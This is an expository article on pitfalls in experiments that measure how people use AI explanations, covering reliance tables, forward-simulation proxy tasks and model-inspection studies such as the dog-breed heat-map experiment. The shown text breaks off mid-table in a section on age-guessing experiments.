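# Study design pitfalls when measuring how humans use AI explanations

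## What these studies try to measure

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many systems now present an explanation next to their answer. In this field, an explanation is anything a designer shows a person as an account of why an AI system gave its output, even if the account is inaccurate. The usual argument for explanations is that AI systems make mistakes, and a doctor or loan officer who can see the reasons for an output should be better able to notice a bad one.

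Whether people notice more mistakes has to be tested in experiments with human participants, and the results so far conflict. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Participants in some studies deferred to the AI over their own judgement, while in others there was little sign of this. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflicting results to poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context, and too little testing with the people who would use the system.

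### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to play staff in a student support office and judge which students would drop out. One group saw only the prediction, "graduate" or "dropout". The other also saw the three facts about the student that fitted the prediction best, highlighted in green or red in a table of grades, exams and tuition debt. When the input is an image, such as a photo of a skin lesion, the scores usually appear as a heat map that highlights the influential regions.

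Other explanations work by comparison. An example-based explanation shows an earlier case that got the same output, and a prototype shows a typical member of the class. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if this patient's blood pressure had been lower, the system would have ranked another patient as more urgent.

Explanations can also be written reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable and give a short rationale, which participants read beside the verdict. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, is similar but longer. Researchers differ on what such text should do. At a 2025 seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation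 as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not describe what the model did. Others want a faithful report of the model's process. A good argument might be enough for someone checking an answer but not for someone checking the model.

All of these are local explanations, meaning they concern one output. A global explanation describes the system as a whole. For example, a model card documents a model's training data, known biases and intended uses. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application as an example of a local explanation, and suggests that global explanations matter more when the goal is to detect bias or understand a scientific phenomenon.

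### Advice, supervision and inspection

The same explanation, such as a heat map, can serve people in different roles. In most of these experiments the AI advises, and the person combines its suggestion with their own view to make a decision. This makes sense when the person knows something the AI doesn't. When the person is a supervisor instead, the AI makes the decisions, often more accurately than the person could, and the person watches for anomalies and steps in. This is the usual meaning of human oversight, and the role that laws requiring oversight mostly refer to. Spillner and colleagues, who draw this distinction, warn that people taking advice may trust the AI too much and disregard their own intuition, while supervisors may trust it too little and lose the benefit of its accuracy.

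An auditor examines a model before release to find faults, not to decide individual cases. One such fault is reliance on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, like a hospital tag on an X-ray. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of that seminar, treats the joint performance of person and AI as irrelevant to this kind of audit. It emphasizes instead whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanation accurately reflects it. So evidence that heat maps help people price cars is only weak evidence that they help an auditor find a hospital tag.

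### The causal question

For both advice and supervision, these studies try to measure how adding, removing or replacing the explanation changes a person's decision, and whether that change tracks the AI's correctness.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) formally defines the effect of an AI recommendation on judges' bail decisions. For each case *i*, *D<sub>i</sub>*(1) is the judge's decision with the recommendation in view, and *D<sub>i</sub>*(0) is the decision without it. The effect is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because the judge decides each case only once, so researchers randomly assign cases to the two conditions and compare averages.

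To measure the effect of an explanation in the same way, an experimenter shows both groups the AI's output but gives only one group the explanation. Without the other group as a control, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the output. The experimenter can also replace the explanation with irrelevant text. If that text changes decisions as much as a relevant explanation does, the explanation's content isn't causing the change. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls the causal effect of giving people an explanation its "behavioral value" and distinguishes it from what an ideal decision-maker could have gained from the same information.

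The second half of the question requires measuring the explanation's effect separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. *F*(1) is 1 if the person follows the AI when the explanation is present and 0 otherwise, and *F*(0) is defined the same way when the explanation is absent. The effect in each group is the average of *F*(1) − *F*(0). If both averages are positive and equal, the explanation has only made people more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it is right. If the explanation helps people catch errors, the average for the wrong cases must be negative.

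### The reliance table

An AI's output can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. The other two, following a right output and rejecting a wrong one, are appropriate reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes a simple diagram of the four outcomes.

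The used-car experiment shows why the split matters. Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars, and asked each to label 16 listings as reasonable or overpriced. Three automotive experts had determined the correct labels. The researchers chose the pool of listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of it. Half the participants got written explanations. The experiment also varied whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, and the figures below average over that variation. In each cell, the first figure is the rate without explanations and the second is the rate with them.

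| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Appropriate reliance: 69.9% → 74.6% | Underreliance: 30.1% → 25.4% |
| AI wrong | Overreliance: 60.0% → 62.3% | Appropriate reliance: 40.0% → 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. The whole gain came from people following right advice more often (the top row). They did not get better at rejecting wrong advice (the bottom row), though this estimate is imprecise because each person saw only about four wrong verdicts. The data are compatible with anything from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase in the odds of a justified rejection. Still, the results give no evidence that participants used the explanations to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

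The gain also depends on the share of cases the AI gets right. If the AI had been right on only half of the listings and people had shifted in the same way, the improvement would have been 1.2 points. A participant who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 75%, while the best group in the experiment averaged 66.9%. Decision accuracy can therefore go up because people have stopped overseeing the AI. A supervisor needs discrimination, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

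The table doesn't show whether a person who "follows" a correct output would have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them asked participants for an initial decision before showing the AI's advice. Adding that decision splits the four outcomes into eight, and several formulas for reliance build on it.

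### Using it, liking it, deciding better

Researchers often describe an explanation as "helpful", and the word can cover three separate findings.

Studies of AI explanations try to measure whether people used the explanation, liked it, or made better decisions with it. People used the explanation if their decisions differ depending on whether it was there. Researchers learn whether people liked it from questionnaires about trust, satisfaction or perceived understanding. They can establish whether people decided better only by comparing the decisions with the right answers. One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. Someone persuaded by a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict has used the explanation and decided worse. Someone else may enjoy a colourful heat map and ignore it. A third person may reject a bad car valuation because a dent is visible in the photograph, and so decide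 well without using the explanation.

In the student dropout experiment, Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the trust people reported and how they acted on the AI's advice, and concluded that researchers should measure the two separately. Raees and Papangelis give a reason to expect this weak correlation. One person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. They also warn that a common behavioural measure, the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the AI, doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate unless someone checks which of the AI's outputs were correct.

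### Three kinds of validity

Shadish, Cook and Campbell wrote the standard scheme for classifying the ways a study can fail to support its conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts this scheme to experiments that give people access to AI.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. For example, a measure of "appropriate reliance" lacks construct validity if it counts only how often participants agree with the AI.

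Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that the explanation, rather than something else, caused the difference. Random assignment rules out many other causes, but not all of them. Participants in the control arm may secretly consult a chatbot, or the provider may update the model halfway through. The group with explanations also has more to read and may simply look at each case for longer, which is one reason to give the control arm an empty explanation instead of none.

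External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and systems, and it is an obvious weakness of the field. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI instead of running a real one. The dropout experiment belongs to both groups because its participants came from an online recruitment platform and the experimenters picked the AI's errors at random. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge of the medical task they were judging.

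The three are independent. For example, a tightly controlled experiment on crowd workers can establish cause and effect beyond reasonable doubt but still be of very little use to a hospital.

### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, a study might have doctors make diagnoses and measure whether the explanations help them identify more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline that is easy to overlook, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

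Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it cheaply. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for clarity, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had shown that the type of model was understandable.

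They did not mean the levels to be interchangeable, and they listed as open problems which simplified tasks and which formal properties predict success in real applications. They also wrote that a human-grounded test should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct. That is reasonable for comparing explanations in general. But it matters a great deal for oversight, because it removes the distinction between the two rows of the reliance table, so a good score can't show that anyone would catch a mistake.

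### How often anyone tests with people

Most explainable AI papers seem to evaluate their methods without human participants. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. A narrower search for phrases like "user evaluation" or "human experiment" left 253. Three people scored each of these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original set, had tested the proposed method with human participants.

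The figure is best read as a lower bound. The narrower search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one from a short list ("experiment", "test", "trial", "feedback" and a few others) that omits "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", a very common phrase in this field. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. In an earlier survey that they cite, Nauta and colleagues read 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included evaluations with users. The true share depends heavily on which papers are included in the total, but by either count the large majority had no such evaluation.

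Not all of the 128 papers contained good tests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. In many, participants answered yes or no to whether they found the output explainable, or chose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative.

Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow gave a talk titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" (XAI is short for explainable AI) at the 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Stumpf compared current research with the field's aims as of 2016, which were to explain a decision and the reasoning behind it to a user without AI expertise, so that the user understands the system better and trusts it appropriately. Stumpf argued that researchers have accumulated technical scores under inconsistent names, that many studies never involve people, and that those that do lack consistent measures.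 Another speaker, Timo Speith, had counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications.

The participants then designed example experiments of uneven quality. For hospital triage, they proposed including a group that sees the AI's recommendation without an explanation, and reporting cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong, as the causal question requires. For an audit of a hiring system, they proposed showing people several interfaces and asking them in a questionnaire how well they thought the AI did its job.

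## Proxy tasks: predicting the AI instead of making the decision

Testing whether people catch an AI's mistakes requires cases with known answers, participants who can judge them, and enough AI errors for a reliable measurement. This is expensive, so many researchers use a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. A common choice is forward simulation, in which the participant predicts the AI's output.

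### How forward simulation works

In a typical trial, the participant looks at an input and an explanation and guesses what the AI will output. The guess counts as correct if it matches the output, even when the output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) used this rule to test explanations for a system that identifies birds in photographs. A participant who recognised the bird still failed the trial if the system misidentified it and they hadn't predicted that.

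Forward simulation measures how often a participant's response matches the AI's output, while a test of the real decision measures how often it matches the true answer. If there are only two possible answers, the same response is correct on both tests when the AI is right, and opposite responses are correct when it is wrong. Someone who knows every true answer and gives it will therefore score 75% at simulating an AI that is right 75% of the time. A participant who scores 100% at simulation has predicted all of the AI's wrong answers, but may not know that any of them are wrong.

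Proxy tasks appeal mostly for practical reasons. The AI's output is the right answer on every trial, so researchers don't have to pay experts to label the cases. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) put the cost of testing one explanation method at about $50 per scenario. They also defend the task on principle, arguing that people who understand the rules a system follows should be able to use them to predict what it will do in new cases.

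Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) showed people a yes/no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" This variant is called counterfactual simulation. People predicted better when they could read the model's written reasoning, although the size of the gain depended on how the question had changed.

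Some researchers now also replace the participants with language models, so both the task and the participants are substitutes for the real ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these artificial participants can bypass the explanation.

### The meal experiments

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same materials for a proxy task and a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. The question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time.

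Each participant saw two kinds of AI explanation, one in each half of the session. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of other plates that the AI had identified as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that participants could reason from general facts (nuts and cream cheese are fatty, so this cake probably is too).

In the proxy experiment, participants saw the true fat content of the plate and predicted what the AI would decide. The final analysis included 183 people. In the second experiment, participants didn't see the true fat content and made the decision themselves. Of the 102 people analysed, 65 got the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 got the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

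| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: rules | Deciding: examples | Deciding: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people preferring it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct responses when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the AI with examples when they were predicting its decisions, and the AI with rules when they were making their own. In the proxy task, they did equally well with both kinds of explanation, averaging 64% accuracy overall. In the real decision task, they rejected 63% of wrong recommendations with examples but only 48% with rules, the kind they preferred. The proxy scores did not show this gap. People's preferences in the proxy task happened to favor the better design, but they did not predict which design people would prefer when making real decisions.

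In one photograph, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the plate with the four "similar" examples could see the mistake. Overall accuracy in the real decision would not have shown this benefit of examples. When the AI was right, people scored 78% with examples and 81% with rules, and there was no significant difference across all cases.

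### Attention, and other explanations

Buçinca and colleagues then watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the real decision in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences matched the results of the proxy experiment.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the pattern to the proxy task forcing people to study the explanations, which leads them to prefer the kind that takes less effort. Participants in the proxy experiment rated the rules as more demanding. People making the real decision can ignore the explanations. The researchers suspect that many found the ingredient lists too much work and just accepted the recommendation, and that some thought the AI more competent because its explanations looked demanding. Having to talk about the explanations would force people to study them, as the proxy task does.

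This account is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure attention. The proxy task also requires less attention than this account implies. Participants could see the true fat content, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%, higher than the average participant, without reading any explanations.

Other differences could have shifted people's preferences. The researchers recruited separately for the two online experiments and paid $2 for one and $5 for the other. The think-aloud participants were not online workers. They also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when the recommendations came with examples, a result that points the other way.

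The firmest result is the comparison between examples and rules in the real decision, because the same 65 people saw both. The researchers also repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Still, each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation.

The evidence that the explanations helped at all is much weaker. People with explanations got 74% right and people with only the recommendation got 68%, but the second figure comes from 19 people. The statistical test also overstates the certainty, because it treated all 2,016 answers as independent when they came from 84 people. Buçinca and colleagues didn't report how often those 19 people rejected wrong recommendations. People were better at catching the AI's errors with examples than with rules, but they may have been no better than people with no explanation.

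### Easier to predict, harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which displayed the weight of each feature, and others saw a black box. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, every version of the model predicted the same price and only the presentation differed.

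In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own price. On the guessing task, known as forward simulation, people with the clear two-feature model were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $239,000 for people with the eight-feature black box. But when people made the actual decision, estimating the real prices, the two groups' average errors were almost the same, at $233,000 with the clear model and $234,000 with the black box.

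Displaying the weights didn't always help people predict the model's output, either. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made the worst guesses, with an average error of $261,000.

The last apartments in the session tested whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box, even though they could see the bathroom weight and should have been in the best position to spot the problem.

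A second experiment with typical US prices gave the same result, but a third didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they set their final price, so people who could simulate the model well saw an inflated number and may have anchored on it. The displayed weights may also have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants never guessed the model's prediction, and they priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

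The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the difference came back. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people with the clear model gave an average price of $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for people with the black box. Anchoring on the guess therefore can't be the whole cause. When a message flagged the apartment as a possible outlier, both groups averaged $1.27 million, which supports the idea that the weights had been distracting people.

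The participants were lay people using a simple model, and a different display might not have distracted them. But the experiments show that an explanation can make an AI easier to predict and its mistakes harder to correct. They also give a reason to measure prediction and decisions in separate groups, since guessing the AI's output may influence a person's later decision.

In the apartment experiments, people found a clear model easier to simulate when it used fewer features. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked whether simulation results carry over to choosing between models. They showed 796 people feature attributions for two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. They varied the number of features shown from 1 to 19 and found no evidence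 that it affected people's choices.

Some of their participants saw random attributions, which contained no information about either model. On one version of the data, these participants still chose correctly 60.2% of the time, probably because the screen also showed an error figure for each model, and choosing the model with the lower figure was correct in six trials out of ten. Without the random-attribution control, a researcher might have credited the explanations with that result.

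### What simulation does measure

Colin and colleagues defend forward simulation as a test of whether people have learned how a model works, and their design avoids several of the faults described above. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 in each of three image tasks. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice.

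Some participants studied the images with heat maps made by one of six methods, and others saw no explanation. A control group saw heat maps that marked the eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model.

Participants no longer saw heat maps during the test, since an explanation can leak the answer. If a heat map encoded the word "wolf", people could predict the model's answer perfectly without learning anything about the model. In two of the three tasks, the model was also wrong on half of the images, so someone who relied on their own knowledge of animals would score about 50%, rather than the 75% possible in the meal experiment.

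The first task used a model that classified images as wolves or huskies using the background, such as snow. By the final round, people who had studied with the best type of heat map correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs. The figure was 62.9% with no explanation and 61.4% with the uninformative heat map, so the gain didn't come just from having a heat map. In a second task, about classifying leaves, some heat maps helped, but by less.

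In the third task, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the heat maps helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which part of the image influenced the model but not which feature of that part mattered. For example, highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show which ear shape matters. This task was the closest of the three to oversight, because it was meant to help people understand the model's failures.

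*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) examines how people predict an AI's classifications from tables with five attributes, such as the alcohol and sulphate content of a wine. The researchers interviewed 20 students and tested 335 people online. They fitted a computer model of human reasoning, also called CoAX, to each participant's answers to infer the strategy behind them.

One kind of explanation showed a bar for each attribute, pointing towards one label or the other. While the bars were visible, participants added them up in their heads and picked the label with the larger total. This strategy requires very little understanding of the AI, and it works because the bars roughly add up to the AI's output. When the bars were gone, CoAX matched only 32–65% of participants, depending on the dataset, to a strategy of adding up influences they remembered. The rest seemed to rely on a few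 attributes that had mattered in earlier cases.

Another kind of explanation showed how important each attribute was but not which label it favoured, and between 22% and 35% of participants who could see it seemed to ignore it. A simulation score can therefore reflect arithmetic, learning about the AI, or no use of the explanation at all, and researchers need a test without the explanation to tell these apart. On that test, people who had trained with either kind of explanation still generally predicted better than people who had never seen one, so they had learned something about the AI.

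Participants may still gain only a fairly shallow understanding of the AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people predicted how a simulated AI would classify abstract curves, a task where general knowledge was no help. Of the 51 people who got fully accurate heat maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern that determined the AI's output. Some of the others may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words.

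### Is prediction a prerequisite?

Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict the AI "a minimal requirement", and Bin Rawshan and colleagues call it a prerequisite for people and AI to work well together. Both groups acknowledge that good predictions don't guarantee good decisions, but they argue that an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to help them in practice.

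This is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to work by teaching people how the AI behaves. But an explanation can also expose a single mistake, as the photographs of fries did, without helping people predict the next one. People can also catch mistakes by examining the case itself closely. In the apartment experiments, people with the two-feature black box were worse at predicting the model than people with the clear version, but better at correcting it. A low simulation score is a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is useless for oversight.

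### When to use a proxy, and how to check it

Forward simulation is a legitimate measure when prediction is close to the real goal. An auditor may want to know how a model will behave on new inputs, and a supervisor may need to anticipate which cases it will get wrong. It is also a reasonable way to screen explanation designs before a more expensive study, as long as the test hides the explanation, includes plenty of cases where the AI is wrong, and has an uninformative explanation as a control. Accurate predictions of the AI's outputs aren't good evidence that people will reject the wrong ones.

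*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends proxy tasks that are close to real ones, with participants who know something about the subject but not so much that their knowledge drives the result. The survey also notes that researchers have not made the link between proxies and real applications very explicit. Resemblance is not enough, because the meal proxy used the same photographs and kinds of explanation as the real decision and still did not reveal a gap of 15 percentage points.

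A better check is to run both tasks on the same cases. The researcher compares several explanation designs, an uninformative explanation and no explanation, randomly assigning each participant to one of these conditions and to either predicting the AI or making the decision. The researcher then ranks the designs by how well participants predicted the AI, and again by how well those making the decision distinguished the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones.

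If explanation designs rank in the same order on the proxy task as on the actual decision task, the proxy is probably good enough for comparing similar designs on that task. Two designs are too few for this check, because their order would match by chance half the time. With five designs, the full order would match by chance only once in 120 times. The differences between designs also have to be large enough to rank reliably. Researchers need to repeat the check if the task or the AI changes, and with the professionals who will use the system.

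## Model inspection studies and the problem of visible errors

An auditor has to judge a whole model, and predicting individual outputs is at most a step towards that. Model inspection studies test this judgement directly. Researchers build models with known faults, and at least one without, then show participants a sample of each model's outputs and explanations and ask whether they would approve the model. If the explanations help, participants should approve sound models and reject faulty ones.

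Many model faults also make the outputs wrong. Someone who sees a photo of a pug labeled "Great Pyrenees" can reject the model without looking at the explanation. A mistake in the output that participants can spot this way is a visible error. In a study full of visible errors, people will rarely need the explanations, however good they are.

### The dog-breed experiment

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They first got a short guide to the ten dog breeds the software was supposed to recognise.

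For each question, participants saw photos of four breeds, the model's labels, and a heat map for each photo. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to be sold. They then chose one of four listed reasons or wrote their own.

Three methods produced the heat maps. Gradient measures how strongly the model's score for a breed responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages that measurement over 50 copies of the photo with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the measurements along a series of images that gradually change from black to the photo.

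One of the models was sound. The researchers produced four faulty conditions:

- They trained a model on photos in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs.
- They trained a model on photos with randomized breed labels.
- They took a trained model and reset its last layer, which turns the features the network has detected into a breed, to random values.
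- They gave the sound model photos of breeds it had never seen.

The median ratings for three of the five conditions were as follows.

| Model | Labels participants probably saw | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Mostly right | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with matching backgrounds | Mostly right | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | Mostly wrong | 1 | 2 | 1 |

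The appendix gives an average of 1.31 for the random-label model with SmoothGrad, which is doubtful because a median of 2 on this scale requires an average of at least 1.5. This doesn't affect the comparison, because participants rejected that model with every kind of heat map. They also rejected the model with the reset layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. The researchers plotted the ratings for both but didn't list medians.

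In all three conditions, participants mostly said they had based their decisions on the labels. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants had failed to identify defective models from the heat maps and had relied mainly on the model's predictions.

### Errors that anyone could see

This accurately summarizes what participants did, but it is weak evidence about heat maps. A model that picks randomly among ten breeds is right about one time in ten, so a set of four dogs would usually contain three or four wrong labels. The model given unfamiliar breeds could output only the ten breed labels it was trained on, so every label was wrong. Participants had just read a guide to those ten breeds, so in three of the four faulty conditions they had an excellent reason to reject the model before they looked at a heat map.

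Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, object that nobody needs explanations to find a fault like the reset layer, because ordinary accuracy figures reveal it. They argue that explanations matter for models that are right for the wrong reasons, which score well on the usual tests. The unfamiliar breeds are a harder case, since a test set of the ten known breeds would not reveal that problem.

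An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that published the dog-breed experiment, suggested asking only about cases the model had labeled correctly. The researchers replied that a study of debugging has to include wrong predictions. The reviewer answered that people can also debug a model using predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. Both have a point. Wrong predictions belong in the study, but researchers need to analyze them separately from correct ones to measure what the heat maps contribute.

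Adebayo and colleagues give a related caveat. They had chosen breeds they knew, and they write that the task may have led people to rely on the labels. It is unclear whether people would do the same in a subject they know nothing about. Whether an error is visible depends on who is looking. A radiologist might spot a wrong bone-age estimate on an X-ray of a hand, while most other people would have to trust it. For them, a heat map might be the only sign of the error, although they might not know what a good heat map looks like either.

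### The model that used the background

The model trained with matching backgrounds is the informative condition because its heat maps could reveal its reliance on backgrounds. The researchers tested 15 heat-map methods on a simpler model that told birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and compared each map with one made from the background alone. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the methods' average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

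The labels, though, were probably right. According to the appendix, the researchers tested the dog-breed model on images with the same artificial backgrounds. A model that relies on the background should do well on those, and the bird-or-dog model got 97% of such images right.

In this condition, participants did use the heat maps. With each of the three methods, a majority said the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Adebayo and colleagues put more weight on the ratings, which varied widely, and did not consider them a convincing rejection of the model. But two of the three median ratings were 2, compared with 4 for the sound model, so many participants were considerably less willing to sell this one.

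The averages in the appendix also suggest that people didn't look only at labels. The background model averaged 2.35 with Gradient, 1.98 with SmoothGrad and 3.05 with Integrated Gradients. If people had ignored the heat maps, and the photos and labels were similar, the method should have made no difference. With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the sound model 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than the background model. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it about 0.2 points lower. Only some of the heat maps seem to have helped people tell the two models apart.

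It is impossible to say how much the heat maps helped, because every participant saw them in every condition. The "control" mentioned in the appendix is the sound model, which was also shown with heat maps. The photos had artificial backgrounds, such as sand dunes behind every Newfoundland, and participants may have rated the model lower because the pictures looked odd. The odd pictures are unlikely to fully explain the lower ratings, since ratings didn't fall with Integrated Gradients, but a control arm that saw only photos and labels would have settled the question.

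### Crossing the output with the reasons

A better design independently varies whether the model's outputs are right and whether its reasons are sound. Suppose a researcher asks radiologists to inspect models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each X-ray carries a small tag from the hospital that took it. A model with sound reasons uses the lungs, and a model with faulty reasons uses the tag. Half the radiologists see only the diagnoses, and the other half also see heat maps.

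The figures below are invented. They give the share of radiologists who reject the model, first without heat maps and then with them.

| | Sound reasons (lungs) | Faulty reasons (tag) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses right | 10% → 12% | 10% → 45% |
| Diagnoses wrong | 92% → 86% | 92% → 95% |

When the model's diagnoses are wrong and its reasons are faulty, 92% of radiologists reject it without any help. Even a perfect heat map could raise that rate by only 8 percentage points, a ceiling effect that leaves almost no room to measure an improvement.

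When the diagnoses are right but the reasons are faulty, there is room for an increase of up to 90 points, and people can detect the fault only from the heat map. The 35-point increase therefore measures the heat map's effect. Some of that increase might come from general suspicion, because heat maps can look strange even when a model is sound. Subtracting the 2-point increase for the sound model with right diagnoses leaves 33 points.

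The remaining cell, wrong diagnoses with sound reasons, can reveal harm from explanations. In these cases, the model based its diagnosis on the lungs but got it wrong. The heat map looks sensible, and six radiologists in a hundred who would have rejected the model now accept it.

Suppose the researcher had copied the mix of faults in the dog-breed experiment, with one fault that left the diagnoses right and three that made them wrong. With 100 radiologists per fault in each group, there would be 330 rejections with heat maps and 286 without, so about 87% of the rejections would have happened without the heat maps. Most radiologists would truthfully say they had relied on the diagnoses. The researcher might conclude that people don't use heat maps, even though the heat maps had raised rejections from 10% to 45% in the one condition where they were needed.

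The two cells with right diagnoses should differ only in the model's reasons. The researcher can do this by training two models on the same X-rays, with tags that match the diagnosis for one model and tags placed at random for the other. Participants then see tagged X-rays that both models diagnose correctly. The images and diagnoses are identical, so participants who see no heat maps should rate the two models the same. If their ratings differ, the cause is either chance or some difference in the materials, and the researcher has to find out which.

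Furby and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, divided lay participants into eight groups, one for each combination of an accurate or inaccurate model and one of four displays. One display had no explanation, which provides the control arm that the dog-breed experiment lacked. But an accurate model can still rely on bad reasons, so varying accuracy tests the rows of the table but not the columns.

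### Good predictions with faulty heat maps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did the opposite and kept the outputs constant while varying the heat maps. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Everyone who saw an AI's guess got it from the same reasonably good model. Some also saw that model's heat maps, which mostly marked the areas around the eyes and lines on the face. Others saw heat maps from a second model, trained on photos in which the background's brightness depended on the person's age, so its maps often marked the background too. Another group saw random blobs that avoided the face.

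| Display | Average error of the final guess (years) |
|---|---|
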